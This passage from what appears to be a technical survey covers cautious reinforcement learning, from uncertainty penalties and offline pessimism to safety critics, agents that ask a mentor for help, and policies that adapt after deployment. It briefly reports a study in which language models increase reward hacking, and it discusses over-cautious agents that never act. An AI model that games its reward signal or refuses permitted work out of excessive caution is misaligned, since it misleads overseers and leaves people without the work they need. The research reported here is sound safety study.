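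cost = λ × variance of the predictions + 25 × average collision probability + 2 × time to goal.

The weight λ rose steadily from −50,000 to 200 during training. If the predictions for a movement had a standard deviation of 0.1, and so a variance of 0.01, the movement's cost would fall by 500 at the start of training, far more than the 25 that a guaranteed collision would add. By the end, the same variance would raise the cost by 2, as much as one extra unit of travel time or an 8-percentage-point rise in the chance of a collision. The early bonus mattered when an obstacle stood close to the vehicle's starting point. In that case, training with a constant λ got stuck on a policy that collided in 80% of runs, while the rising λ led to a better one.

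Lütjens and colleagues then disturbed the vehicle's observations in four ways not used in training. The vehicle had fewer collisions than one without the uncertainty term when they added noise, hid the pedestrian's position or hid the pedestrian's velocity. When they randomly dropped observations, both vehicles had about the same number of collisions, although the measured uncertainty was more than twice as high as with added noise. The comparison vehicle had λ = 0 throughout, so it also lacked the exploration bonus, and the other vehicle's advantage may come partly from better training.

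Lütjens and colleagues trained the vehicle with pedestrians who moved aside, then tested it with pedestrians who didn't. Its estimated uncertainty did not rise significantly, although a person would consider the change important. A penalty on uncertainty can make a policy cautious only about dangers that raise the estimate.

### Actions that stay unfamiliar

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent can't try an uncertain action to find out what it does. If a careful driver recorded all the delivery robot's training data, the recordings may include no driving near the edge of a staircase, and more recordings by the same driver won't add any. The usual response is pessimism, which means giving low values to actions that the data rarely cover.

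The agent has to be pessimistic while it learns, because the Bellman equation passes errors back to earlier states. If the agent overestimates an action at the top of the stairs, it will also overestimate the corridor that leads there. Chen and colleagues describe a version of Q-learning that subtracts a penalty at every update to allow for limited data. *UNIQ* instead lowers the value of the next state in proportion to the ensemble's disagreement about it. In the earlier example of the lift and the ramp, five networks gave both routes an average value of 0.50, with standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.38. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves 0.49 for the lift and 0.12 for the ramp, and a corridor that leads only to the ramp loses value too.

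Another common method trains several Q-networks and uses the lowest estimate for each action. Chenreddy and Delage (2026) point out in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this ignores how the estimates for different actions are related. Suppose one network values "left" at 10 and "right" at 2, while a second network reverses these values. A policy that picks each action half the time is worth 6 according to either network. Taking the lowest estimate for each action separately values the policy at 2, although neither network gives both actions a low value.

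Their method, ERSAC, replaces the separate minimums with a set of plausible combinations of values, and the policy maximizes its worst value within that set. In the best-performing versions, the set is an ellipsoid whose shape depends on how the networks' estimates vary together. The table compares the two approaches, with ERSAC using an ellipsoid that covers 90% of the ensemble's estimates. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches a reference policy. Each score is an average over data recorded by risk-seeking, risk-neutral and risk-averse policies.

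| Recorded steps | LunarLander, lowest estimate | LunarLander, ellipsoid | CartPole, lowest estimate | CartPole, ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 69 | 97 | 76 | 79 |
| 10,000 | 93 | 101 | 96 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 98 | 104 | 100 | 100 |

The advantage in LunarLander shrank from 28 points to 6 as the amount of data grew, which is consistent with the ellipsoid helping mainly with poorly covered actions. In CartPole the advantage was small even with 1,000 steps, and both methods scored below the average of 90 achieved by the policies that recorded the data. Chenreddy and Delage tested the policies in the same environments where the data was recorded, so these results concern unfamiliar actions and don't show how a pessimistic policy would behave in a new environment.

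### Choosing the plan that no model strongly rejects

A deployed system can also apply pessimism to whole plans. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) did this for simulated driving in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* They used imitation learning, so their models estimate how likely an expert driver would be to follow a plan, not how much reward it would earn. They trained an ensemble of these models in one town and tested it on roads unlike any in that town. The table gives the percentage of drives in which the car reached its destination without breaking a rule or having an accident.

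| How the car scored a plan | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model's score | 74 | 70 | 20 |
| Highest score from any model | 69 | 75 | 6 |
| Average score | 84 | 97.5 | 38 |
| Lowest score from any model | 87 | 87.5 | 42 |

Using the lowest score roughly doubled the success rate on roundabouts compared with using a single model, but using the average score worked about as well overall. Averaging is also pessimistic here because the scores are logarithms of likelihoods, so the result doesn't show that pessimism is unnecessary. With either method, a very low likelihood from one model is enough to rule out a plan. For example, if two models give a plan likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.0001, its average score is lower than that of a plan to which both give 0.05.

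Even the best method failed on more than half of the roundabout drives. Filos and colleagues therefore added a version that queries an expert when the models' outputs differ too much.

### An eleventh action

In these driving studies, people decided what the car should avoid or whom it should imitate. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) asked whether an agent could work out for itself which actions are cautious. They define caution as aversion to risk from unfamiliarity rather than from chance.

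In the first task, the agent sees a handwritten digit and chooses one of eleven actions. Ten of the actions each name a digit, earning 1 point if correct and 0 otherwise. The eleventh always earns 0.25. After training on 60,000 digits, the agent sees pictures of clothing or letters, for which the task defines no reward. A person would probably choose the eleventh action because it has always earned something. An agent that picks the action with the highest predicted reward usually won't, because it will name a digit if any of those ten predictions exceeds 0.25. With a single network, such an agent chose the eleventh action for less than 2% of the clothing pictures.

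Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained an ensemble of 2,000 networks to predict the reward of each action. They then built a policy with k-of-N optimization, a method that Chen and Bowling published in 2012:

1. Draw N of the reward models at random.
2. Evaluate the current policy under each one, and average the k models under which it does worst.
3. Shift the policy towards actions that would have done better under that average.
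4. Repeat with newly drawn models. They did this 100 times, with N as high as 20.

Suppose four models predict rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for calling a boot a "2", and all four predict 0.25 for the eleventh action and 0 for every other answer. An agent that averages all four predictions (k = 4) gets 0.475 for "2", so it answers "2". An agent that averages only the three lowest (k = 3) gets 0.33 and still answers "2". With k = 2 or k = 1, the average is 0.1, so the agent takes the eleventh action. A smaller share k/N makes the policy more cautious, much as a smaller share of worst cases does in conditional value at risk.

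The networks predict similar rewards for the eleventh action because its reward was the same for every training picture, but their predictions for the other ten differ when a picture is unfamiliar. The algorithm can therefore learn that the eleventh action is safe without being told.

### How often the agent asked for help

Mohammedalamen and colleagues think of the eleventh action as asking for help. They tested the policies in two regimes. In the "all-images" regime, one policy had to do well on average over the set of new pictures, so step 2 picked the models that were worst for the set as a whole. In the "single-image" regime, they optimized separately for each picture, using the models that were worst for that picture. The table shows how often agents chose the eleventh action.

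| Policy | Clothing | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted reward | under 2% | about 1% |
| 1-of-20, all images | 29% | 6% |
| 1-of-20, single image | 89% | 68% |

The regimes differ so much because a model that is pessimistic about one boot may be optimistic about the next, and these effects partly cancel when the policy has to handle all the images together. A robot faces one situation at a time, so the single-image result is more relevant to it, but the robot would need to run a new optimization for each situation.

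Caution did little harm to performance on familiar kinds of pictures. Accuracy on new digits ranged from 96.9% to 99.4% across all the policies. The 1-of-20 policy in the single-image regime had the lowest accuracy and asked for help with 2.8% of digits. The letters it didn't ask for help with usually resembled digits, such as O, S or Z. The networks presumably agreed too closely about those letters to make the policy cautious.

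The result depends on the reward for asking for help. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues raised it from 0.25 to 0.5, cautious agents asked for help with almost every new picture, but the most cautious one also asked about 7.6% of ordinary digits, and its accuracy fell to 92.4%. At 0.1, the cautious agents asked for help with new pictures less often. The algorithm has no task-specific safety rules, but whoever sets this reward decides how cautious the agent will be.

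The agent also needed enough data to learn caution. When the networks were trained with some noise in the rewards and on only 1% of the digits, about 600 pictures, lowering k no longer made the agent ask for help more often with new pictures. The networks hadn't seen enough examples to learn that asking for help reliably earns a reward. With 10% of the digits, the effect returned. The same should apply to a delivery robot. If it rarely stops and waits in training, its networks may be as uncertain about waiting as about crossing a strange floor.

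### When the cautious action changes

A developer could solve the first task by programming the agent to take the eleventh action whenever a detector flags a picture. The next task has no such action. Naming digit a earns a + 1 points if correct and loses (a + 2)/9 points if wrong, so a mistaken "0" loses 0.22 points and a mistaken "9" loses 1.22. A random guess loses 0.1 points on average, whichever digit the agent names. When shown pictures of clothing, the more cautious policies chose lower digits, where mistakes lose fewer points.

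In a third task, help was only sometimes available, and a signal told the agent when. Asking earned 0.05 if help was available and lost 1.22 if it wasn't. The cautious policies often asked about clothing when help was available, but never when it wasn't, choosing low digits instead. Performance on familiar pictures dropped more in this task. In a 2021 version of the paper, Mohammedalamen and colleagues report that when help was available, the most cautious single-image policy named only 84% of digits correctly and asked for help with another 10%.

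In the last task, which involves planning, a car on a small grid drives along a two-lane road at 0 to 3 squares per step but sees only two squares ahead. It earns 1 point for each square it advances, loses 2 for each square off the road and loses twice its speed for hitting an obstacle. Obstacles appear only beside the road in training, but also on it in the test.

Suppose one reward model in five has learned to penalize hitting any obstacle, while the others treat obstacles on the road as harmless. Hitting one at speed 3 then earns 3 − 6 = −3 points according to the first model and 3 according to the rest, for an average of 1.8. Hitting it at speed 1 earns −1 and 1, for an average of 0.6. An agent that maximizes the average score therefore drives fast, while one that maximizes the lowest score drives slowly. In the experiment, too, policies with a smaller k drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles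 and hit them at lower speeds, while the least cautious policies nearly always drove at full speed.

### What k-of-N leaves out

In all these tasks, the agent was uncertain only about rewards. The car, for example, could predict exactly how far it would travel after braking. An agent can also be uncertain about dynamics. A delivery robot on polished stone may correctly rate falling downstairs as bad but be unable to predict how far it will slide. Mohammedalamen and colleagues write that a sound method for uncertain dynamics seems to require policies that depend on the whole history, which makes them very complex.

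An approximate method can still apply the same idea to dynamics. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) trains ten models of how the environment responds and is pessimistic over a subset of five. Its estimates of the policy's return stayed below the true return, and the estimated value of an action dropped when uncertainty rose sharply. The experiments were on offline learning, so they don't test whether the policy becomes cautious in a new environment.

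The k-of-N implementation is also hard to scale. It stores a separate entry for every state and evaluates the policy exactly at each round. Training 2,000 reward models for the small driving grid took about 833 hours of processor time. Mohammedalamen and colleagues prove that the method approaches the best policy for its k-of-N objective as the number of rounds grows, but with five actions and a discount factor of 0.99, their bound is too loose to guarantee anything after the 100 rounds they ran. The policies' measured values had levelled off by then, which is better evidence that 100 rounds were enough.

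### Too much caution

A delivery robot with a very large β might never leave the lobby of a new building. It wouldn't fall, so a developer who counted only falls would consider it a success.

Over-caution can also interfere with learning. A safety critic is a network that estimates the future cost of unsafe behaviour, and the policy is trained to keep that cost down. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains the critic to overestimate the probability of failure so that the agent explores more safely. In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) argue that raising the estimates this way often shrinks the differences between them. If the true costs of two actions are 1 and 4 and the critic puts both near 5, the policy can't learn from those estimates which action is safer.

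The Uncertain Safety Critic raises its cost estimates mainly where it is uncertain, and doubles the weight on this adjustment where the predicted cost is above average. It also refines its most uncertain estimates using similar cases where it is confident. The table gives average results for two tasks in which a simulated car must press buttons while avoiding hazards.

| Method | CarButton1 reward | CarButton1 cost | CarButton2 reward | CarButton2 cost |
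|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety critic | 6.20 | 9.50 | 7.51 | 10.30 |
| Ordinary safety critic | 5.12 | 5.96 | 2.48 | 4.04 |
| Conservative safety critic | 5.48 | 5.57 | 6.45 | 6.49 |
| Uncertain Safety Critic | 6.38 | 6.01 | 7.69 | 6.32 |

Bethell and colleagues report about 40% fewer safety violations, which is consistent with the table's comparison between the new method and an agent that has no safety critic. The new method's safety cost was 37% lower in the first task and 39% lower in the second, with no loss of reward. Compared with the conservative critic, its safety cost was 8% higher in the first task and 3% lower in the second, but these differences are small relative to the variation in the results. Its reward was 16% and 19% higher than the conservative critic's, which supports the claim that a policy can be less cautious at a similar level of safety. The paper reports no tests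 in environments that differ from training.

Another remedy is to vary the level of caution. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that fixed penalties need careful tuning and can restrict later exploration. Its method trains a range of policies, from optimistic to pessimistic, and chooses among them based on the current state.

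More caution in offline training doesn't always make later behaviour safer either. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studies language models that first learn from fixed data and then continue to learn online. It reports that a stronger pull towards the original model in the first stage can increase reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward signal) in the second, although developers often assume it makes that stage safer.

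### When there is no cautious action

Every method here needs some action whose outcome is tolerable and well understood. *Learning When Not to Learn*, for example, considers an agent that can either attempt a task, with possibly unlimited losses, or abstain. The paper proves that a cautious algorithm's average regret per round shrinks towards zero, but assumes that abstaining always earns 0.

Real tasks may not offer a safe action to fall back on. Lütjens and colleagues chose not to penalize speed in uncertain situations because stopping isn't always safe, for example on a motorway. A delivery robot that stops in a lift doorway or in front of a fire exit creates a danger, and refusing an urgent delivery may be catastrophic. If every remaining action is bad, a cautious policy can only choose the least bad one, as the agents did when they named low digits because help was unavailable.

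Often a safe action existed a few steps earlier, as it did for the CoinRun agents before they jumped. Methods that propagate the penalty backwards through the Bellman equation can make the policy turn back before it is too late, if the networks detect that the states ahead are unfamiliar. The developer can also add a safe action, such as a brake that holds on any slope the robot might meet, and use it often enough in training for the networks to learn what it does.

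## Letting the policy ask for help

When the delivery robot can't tell which of its actions are safe, a human operator watching through its camera may be able to, and could take the controls for a few seconds. But the operator's time costs money, and a robot that asks for help at every junction doesn't save any work, so the developer has to decide when it should ask.

### When asking is worth the price

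Suppose the robot fails with probability p if it acts alone, and the operator never fails. Acting alone then costs p × loss on average, so the robot should ask when

p × loss > price.

If a failure loses 100 points and a question costs 1, the robot should ask whenever p is above 1%.

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of p. Suppose the robot faces 1,000 decisions that each have a 5% chance of failure, but it estimates the chance at 0.5%. It expects to lose 0.5 points per decision by acting alone, which is less than the 1 point it would lose by asking, so it never asks. It then fails about 50 times and loses about 5,000 points, when it would have lost only 1,000 by asking every time. If instead the true chance is 0.5% and the robot estimates 5%, it asks every time and loses 1,000 points, when it would have lost about 500 by acting alone. In this example, a tenfold underestimate wastes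 about 4,000 points and a tenfold overestimate wastes about 500. Estimates of risk can stay low in unfamiliar situations, so a developer has good reason to set the threshold below 1%.

The same rule determines whether the robot should call the operator when most alarms are false. In the earlier detector example, only about 8% of alarms were real. If every real alarm would have ended in a failure, ignoring an alarm loses about 8 points on average, so calling the operator is worthwhile if the penalty for a call is 1 point. If the penalty is 10 points, the robot should instead respond in a way that carries a smaller penalty, such as slowing down.

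A robot that remembers answers should ask more readily. If it will meet the same kind of door 20 times and would otherwise run the same risk each time, one question protects it every time, so the threshold for asking at the first door falls to 0.05%.

### Heaven or Hell

Most learning algorithms with regret guarantees work by trying every possible behaviour. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) explains why this fails when some errors are permanent. In the paper's Heaven or Hell problem, an agent chooses once between two actions. One leads to Heaven, where it earns 1 point per step forever, and the other leads to Hell, where it earns nothing forever.

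An agent with no help and no prior knowledge can't be sure of avoiding Hell. Two worlds might differ only in whether going left or going right leads there. If the agent goes left with probability x, it reaches Hell with probability 1 − x in one world and x in the other. These add up to 1, so in at least one of the worlds the chance is 50% or more. Over T steps, the agent's expected loss in that world is at least (T − 1)/2, so its average loss per step doesn't shrink towards zero. More experience doesn't help, because the agent learns which action was right only by taking one of them. Caution doesn't help either, since both actions are equally uncertain. The agent can avoid Hell, though, by asking someone who knows which action is right.

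A person can undo some errors that a robot can't. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot arm that pushes an object off a table and needs a person to put it back. The paper's algorithm learns to detect and avoid such states, so that a person needn't watch the robot constantly. But some errors can't be undone even by a person, such as a robot falling onto someone, and to prevent those the robot has to ask for help before it moves.

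### Asking when nothing similar has come up before

Access to a mentor isn't enough to avoid catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues (2025) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, an algorithm must either keep asking for help on a fixed share of steps or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's answers follow no pattern that the agent can learn, each new situation may be another Heaven or Hell.

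The agent can ask less and less often under two assumptions. One is that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless. The other, called local generalization, is that advice for one state is nearly as safe in a similar state. Let μ(s, a) be the probability of avoiding a catastrophe after taking action a in state s, and let m(s) be the mentor's action. The assumption is that for some constant L and all states s and s′,

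|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × distance(s, s′).

Suppose a mentor has told the robot to take a 5° ramp slowly, and L is 0.02 per degree. On a 5.5° ramp, following that advice is at most 1 percentage point more dangerous than doing what the mentor would do there.

The assumption can fail where a small difference matters a lot. For example, a robot 100 cm tall can drive under a shelf at 101 cm but not under one at 99 cm. Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which the risk of cancer jumps once a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 mm. They reply that a better description of the situation would treat spots just below and just above 3 mm as dissimilar. For the robot, that description would include whether it fits under the shelf.

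The 2026 algorithm maintains a set of candidate policies, each with a weight. At every step, the agent does the following:

1. Propose an action by a random draw based on the candidates' weighted votes.
2. Search the stored answers for a state within a distance ε of the current one where the mentor chose that same action.
3. If there is no such state, ask the mentor, take the mentor's action and store the answer.
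4. Otherwise, take the proposed action.

The agent also asks the mentor on a randomly chosen share of steps, even if the state is familiar. It then divides the weight of every candidate that disagrees with the mentor's answer by about 2.7. In Heaven or Hell, the agent has no stored answers at the start, so it asks before its first move.

The search in step 2 limits the damage from a wrong proposal. If the agent acts without help, the mentor has approved the same action in a state no more than ε away, so the action adds at most Lε to the risk of catastrophe. A smaller ε makes the agent safer but also makes it ask more often.

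### How many questions the guarantee needs

The 2026 paper proves that over T steps, the regret and the number of questions both grow no faster than

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

ignoring constants and logarithms, where n is the number of dimensions that describe a state. Regret here compares the agent with the mentor, who need not be optimal, so a robot with a careless mentor may be careless too.

The exponent follows from the algorithm's settings. The agent asks at random about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) times in total. That leaves about T^(1/(2n+2)) steps on which its proposal differs from the mentor's choice. The algorithm sets ε to T^(−2/(2n+2)), so these steps together add about

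T^(1/(2n+2)) × T^(−2/(2n+2)) = T^(−1/(2n+2))

to the risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe can cost at most about T points, and multiplying by T gives the exponent in the theorem. Questions about unfamiliar states number about 1/εⁿ, or T^(2n/(2n+2)), which is fewer than the random ones. The exponent is below 1 for every n, so the share of steps with a question eventually approaches zero.

How soon this happens depends heavily on n. The table sets all the constants to 1.

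| Dimensions | Exponent | Questions in a million steps | Steps needed before only 10% have a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 32,000 (3%) | 10,000 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 100,000 (10%) | 1 million |
| 10 | 21/22 | 534,000 (53%) | 10²² |
| 100 | 201/202 | 934,000 (93%) | 10²⁰² |

A robot that makes ten decisions per second would need about 32 trillion years to take 10²² steps. The bound on the added risk of catastrophe shrinks just as slowly, and with ten dimensions and a million steps it is also about 53%, too high to offer much assurance. These figures show how the bounds scale and don't predict how often a real robot would ask for help. The true constants could make the bounds larger, while a robot whose situations vary in only a few ways might need to ask far fewer questions.

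Plaut and colleagues write that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest that starting with recorded data could reduce the number of questions, because the agent would no longer need to cover the whole state space by asking. The proof also assumes that the agent observes everything relevant and measures distances between states perfectly. Measuring distances perfectly amounts to having a perfect OOD detector, and the detectors tested to date are far from perfect.

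### Choosing a threshold without an expert

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) tested practical rules for asking for help. Its benchmark, YRC-Bench (for "yield and request control"), has a "novice" policy that has mastered its training tasks and an expert that can take over in harder test tasks. At each step, a coordination policy, which can observe the novice's internal calculations but not the expert's, decides which of them acts. The expert is also unavailable during training. The published version, *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), calls this setting YRC-0.

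The benchmark covers 19 environments: 3 grid worlds, 11 Procgen games and 5 tasks in which a simulated robot arm follows written instructions. The penalty for each step of help is a fraction α of the expert's average reward per step. If the expert earns 8 points in a typical episode of 200 steps, its average is 0.04, so at α = 0.5 the policy loses 0.02 points for each step of help. Leaving the whole task to the expert then earns about 4 points, and about nothing at α = 1. Each method's score combines its results over a range of values of α.

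A rule such as "ask when confidence is below 0.7" needs a threshold, but the developer has neither the expert nor the test tasks to tune it on. Danesh and colleagues therefore simulate the test. They train a weakened novice on only a few of the training tasks. The real novice, the policy that will be deployed, stands in for the expert, and the full set of training tasks stands in for the test tasks. For the delivery robot, a policy trained in 10 buildings would ask a policy trained in 200 for help in those 200 buildings. The developer would keep the threshold that worked best and use it when the 200-building policy asks a human operator for help in a new building.

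The rehearsal is realistic only if the weakened novice performs about as badly as the real novice will in deployment, so the developer needs some idea of how badly that will be. Danesh and colleagues left out several environments where they couldn't match the two novices well enough, and report that the method worked poorly in many of them. The results for the other 19 environments probably make the method look more reliable than it would be in general.

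### Why random questions did so well

Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods and more than 2,600 coordination policies. No single method had the best score in more than 3 of the 19 environments, but in 14 of them the best method was one that used the rehearsal.

One of the strongest methods asked for help at random, with a probability chosen in the rehearsal. Confidence scores, such as the probability of the novice's preferred action, clearly beat Deep SVDD, a learned OOD detector, in 10 of the 19 environments. This suggests that a developer should try the simpler confidence scores first, although they clearly won in only about half of the environments and Deep SVDD was the only OOD detector tested.

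Asking for help at random may work well because the requests are spread throughout an episode, so an occasional expert action can free a novice that is stuck. But it would protect poorly against catastrophes. A robot that asks on 20% of steps, whatever the danger, acts alone on 80% of the steps where a mistake would make it fall down the stairs. The benchmark measures average reward, so its results don't show which methods prevent the most catastrophes.

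To find out what held the methods back, Danesh and colleagues replaced parts of them with versions that had access to the test tasks and the expert. Choosing the threshold with this access helped little in most environments. Training a neural network to decide when to ask, also with this access, improved results substantially in 10 of the 19 environments. The main weakness was therefore the rule, since a single threshold on a single score can't represent a complicated strategy. These networks also did better in 15 environments with the raw observations than with only the novice's internal calculations. The novice had trained only to act alone, and its network apparently held little usable information about when it needed help.

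An agent pursuing the wrong goal may not recognize when it needs help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem in CoinRun agents. Asking for help consistently improved their performance, but methods based on the agent's internal state asked only after it had made a mistake. Further tests suggested that the agent's network didn't represent the coin at all. A delivery robot that has learned to go to the front desk could likewise be confident all the way there, because the recipient's location never affected its calculations.

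Language-model agents can also fail to notice that they need help. In *HiL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents tasks with incomplete or ambiguous instructions. The agents solved 75–89% of tasks when given full information, but only 4–24% when they had to detect the gaps themselves and ask about them. Reinforcement learning improved their judgement about when to ask.

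### Slow, tired and mistaken experts

A real operator sometimes fails. If the task fails with probability q after the robot asks, the robot should ask only when

(p − q) × loss > price.

With the same loss and price as before, setting q to 2% raises the threshold from 1% to 3%. If q is as large as p, asking is never worthwhile.

Delay raises q, because an answer that arrives after the robot has fallen is useless. If a robot moves at 1 metre per second and its operator takes 15 seconds to respond, it has to ask 15 metres before the stairs or stop and wait. Asking early requires predicting further ahead, and such predictions were much less accurate in the CoinRun experiments with ensembles. Stopping is better if the robot can do it safely. A developer should measure how long operators really take to respond, including when several robots call at once.

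Asking often can also make the answers worse. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) simulates experts whose error rate depends on how many cases the system has already sent them. Suppose an operator's error rate rises from 2% to 6% after 100 questions. The threshold for asking then rises from 3% to 7%, and a robot that spent those 100 questions on false alarms will get less reliable help at the staircase. The simulation leaves out short-term recovery, so it doesn't show how much a break would help. YRC-Bench can't capture this effect because it assumes a fixed penalty per step and uses simulated experts. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) also studies experts who change over time.

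Even sensible advice can do harm if the agent applies it too widely. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent learning the video game Kangaroo was given the rule "whenever you are on a ladder, go up", which raised its estimated value of climbing up. The agent then got stuck in a loop, climbing down ladders so that it could climb up again. Without the advice, it had learned to play nearly optimally. In a block-stacking task, however, asking an expert about the specific situations that caused trouble improved learning.

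### Learning from an imperfect controller

The expert can also be a program, such as a factory's existing hand-tuned controller. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (Berthelot, Preux and Akrour, 2026) compares five ways for a policy to consult such a controller during training. It covers learning from imperfect help, but not when a deployed robot should call for help. All five methods build on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous actions such as steering. The table gives typical returns for two of the four tasks: flying an aircraft along a circle, where the controller is weak, and controlling the levels in four tanks, where it is strong.

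| Method | How it uses the controller | Aircraft | Tanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | Not at all | −6,099 | 243.1 |
| IBRL | Takes its action if that has the higher estimated value | 9,536 | 239.4 |
| JSRL, curriculum | Lets it start each episode, for less and less time | 9,291 | 239.0 |
| JSRL, warm start | Lets it act alone early in training | 9,651 | 237.2 |
| Residual SAC | Adds a limited correction to its action | 3,211 | 250.4 |
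| EDGE | Picks between the two at random, favouring the one with the higher cautious estimate | 9,409 | 242.7 |

Even a weak controller helped a lot with the aircraft, which crashes if it flies badly. Residual SAC gained the least there because its limited correction couldn't make up for the controller's large errors. With the tanks, the limit helped because the policy started out as good as the controller and needed only small changes.

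IBRL did slightly worse with the tanks than learning without an expert. Berthelot and colleagues attribute this to IBRL taking the controller's action wherever it looks better, so the policy gets no new evidence about its own action there and can't improve it reliably.

Berthelot and colleagues then mistuned the aircraft's controller during training. The warm-start method, which had the best score with the original controller, fell to −6,590, slightly below learning with no expert. Its memory had been filled with examples of the controller's bad flying, and it received no guidance after that. EDGE also dropped sharply, to −4,745, so consulting the controller throughout training gave only limited protection. When they instead disturbed the aircraft in deployment, Residual SAC was the only method that kept a positive return.

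For the tanks and a glass furnace, they recommend deploying the existing controller directly, because no method that learned from it clearly beat it. This conflicts with their report that the furnace controller's return was 80% of what SAC achieved alone, which would make the learned policy better. In either case, consulting the controller raised the furnace return by at most 0.3% over SAC alone. Before building a system around an expert, a developer should measure the expert, the policy alone and the two together on the same tasks.

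### Handing control back

After an operator takes over, the system needs a way to decide when the robot should resume control. Many earlier systems let an agent only request help, whereas a coordination policy in YRC-Bench can take control back at any step. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) gives a rule for both handing over control and taking it back. A mentor chooses the next action whenever the agent's estimate of its future value falls to −1 or below, and the agent resumes once the estimate recovers. So that the agent keeps learning from mentors, they also take over at random for longer periods, which become rarer over time.

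If a robot chooses at every step whether to ask for help, control can pass back and forth too often. Suppose each call to an operator carries a penalty of 1 point for the effort of understanding the scene, plus 0.02 points for each second of driving. Another 50 seconds of driving then adds the same penalty as a new call, so the operator should keep driving if the robot will probably need help again within that time. A developer can reduce switching by setting the estimated-risk threshold for returning control below the one for requesting help.

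The operator may also leave the robot somewhere its policy would never have gone. Danesh and colleagues point out that the expert's presence is itself a distribution shift, since the novice trained without an expert. If the operator avoids a blocked corridor by using a service lift, the robot may get control back in a basement unlike anything in its training buildings. Developers should therefore include handovers in their tests and start some training episodes where operators are likely to leave the robot.

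## Letting the policy adapt after deployment

An operator can guide a robot through one bad moment, but if the floors are slippery throughout a building, the robot has to move differently all day. To prepare for this, a developer can train either a fixed policy that behaves the same way in every setting, which is what domain randomization usually produces, or a policy that works out its setting and adjusts. Biedenkapp writes the two as π(s) and π(s, c), where c is the context. In deployment c is often hidden, so the second kind of policy has to infer it from its first steps.

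### When to test the floor

Suppose a walking robot enters a building where the floor is either ice or carpet. The right gait earns 5 points more than the wrong one. The robot can first slide one foot across the floor, which loses 1 point but shows for certain whether it is ice or carpet.

Without the test, the robot should use the gait for the more likely floor. Let p be the probability that this gait is wrong. Skipping the test loses 5p points on average and testing loses 1, so the robot should test when

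5p > 1,

which means p > 0.2. In other words, it should test if its probability of ice is between 20% and 80%. The threshold moves when the details change:

| Change to the example | Test when | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5p > 1 | 0.20 |
| The test gives the wrong answer 10% of the time | 5p > 1 + 0.5 | 0.30 |
| The robot will make ten deliveries on the same floor | 50p > 1 | 0.02 |
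| The test has a 1% chance of causing a fall that loses 100 points | 5p > 1 + 1 | 0.40 |
| The test has a 2% chance of causing that fall | 5p > 1 + 2 | Never |

In the last row, p would have to exceed 0.6, but it can't exceed 0.5 because the robot already uses the gait for the more likely floor. A dangerous test can therefore be worse than a guess. Testing is also pointless if a fixed policy loses less on either floor than the test does. For example, if a third gait loses only 0.8 points on either floor, the robot has no reason to lose 1 point finding out which floor it is on.

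### Estimating the setting from recent movement

The cheapest test is a movement the robot would make anyway. When a robot sends a command to its joints, the movement that results depends on friction, load and motor strength. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, used this to let a four-legged robot adapt in a fraction of a second. Their method, rapid motor adaptation, works as follows:

1. In a simulator, train a base policy with PPO and give it information that the real robot won't have. A network compresses 17 numbers about the environment, such as load and friction, into eight, and the policy receives those eight.
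2. Train a second network, the adaptation module, to predict the eight numbers from the last half second of states and actions. The simulator supplies the correct answers.
3. On the real robot, run the base policy with the module's latest estimate.

The module learned from data collected while the robot walked using the module's own imperfect estimates. Data from a robot given perfect estimates would have shown only smooth walking, which would have prepared the module poorly for stumbles.

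The table gives success rates in simulation, where conditions changed during each episode and could go slightly beyond the training ranges.

| Policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Receives the true eight numbers | 76.2% |
| Estimates the eight numbers (RMA) | 73.5% |
| Fixed policy from domain randomization | 62.4% |
| Estimates the original physical parameters | 56.5% |
| Base policy without the adaptation module | 52.1% |
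| Fits the eight numbers to 40,000 samples from the test environment | 41.7% |

RMA closed about four-fifths of the gap between the fixed policy and the fully informed one. Estimating the physical parameters directly worked less well, perhaps because different parameters can have the same effect on movement. The robot doesn't need to distinguish a heavy load from weak motors if both require the same action. The method in the last row adapted too slowly for conditions that kept changing. It would also be risky on a real robot, which could fall while collecting the samples.

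A current successor estimates joint ranges and body mass from 0.4 seconds of movement. Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, tested it on a real Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, with ten trials per condition:

| Change to the robot | Success without adaptation | Success with adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| One leg limited to 30% of its normal range | 20% | 80% |
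| One leg limited to 10% of its normal range | 0% | 30% |
| 2.5 kg load | 30% | 70% |
| 5 kg load | 0% | 50% |

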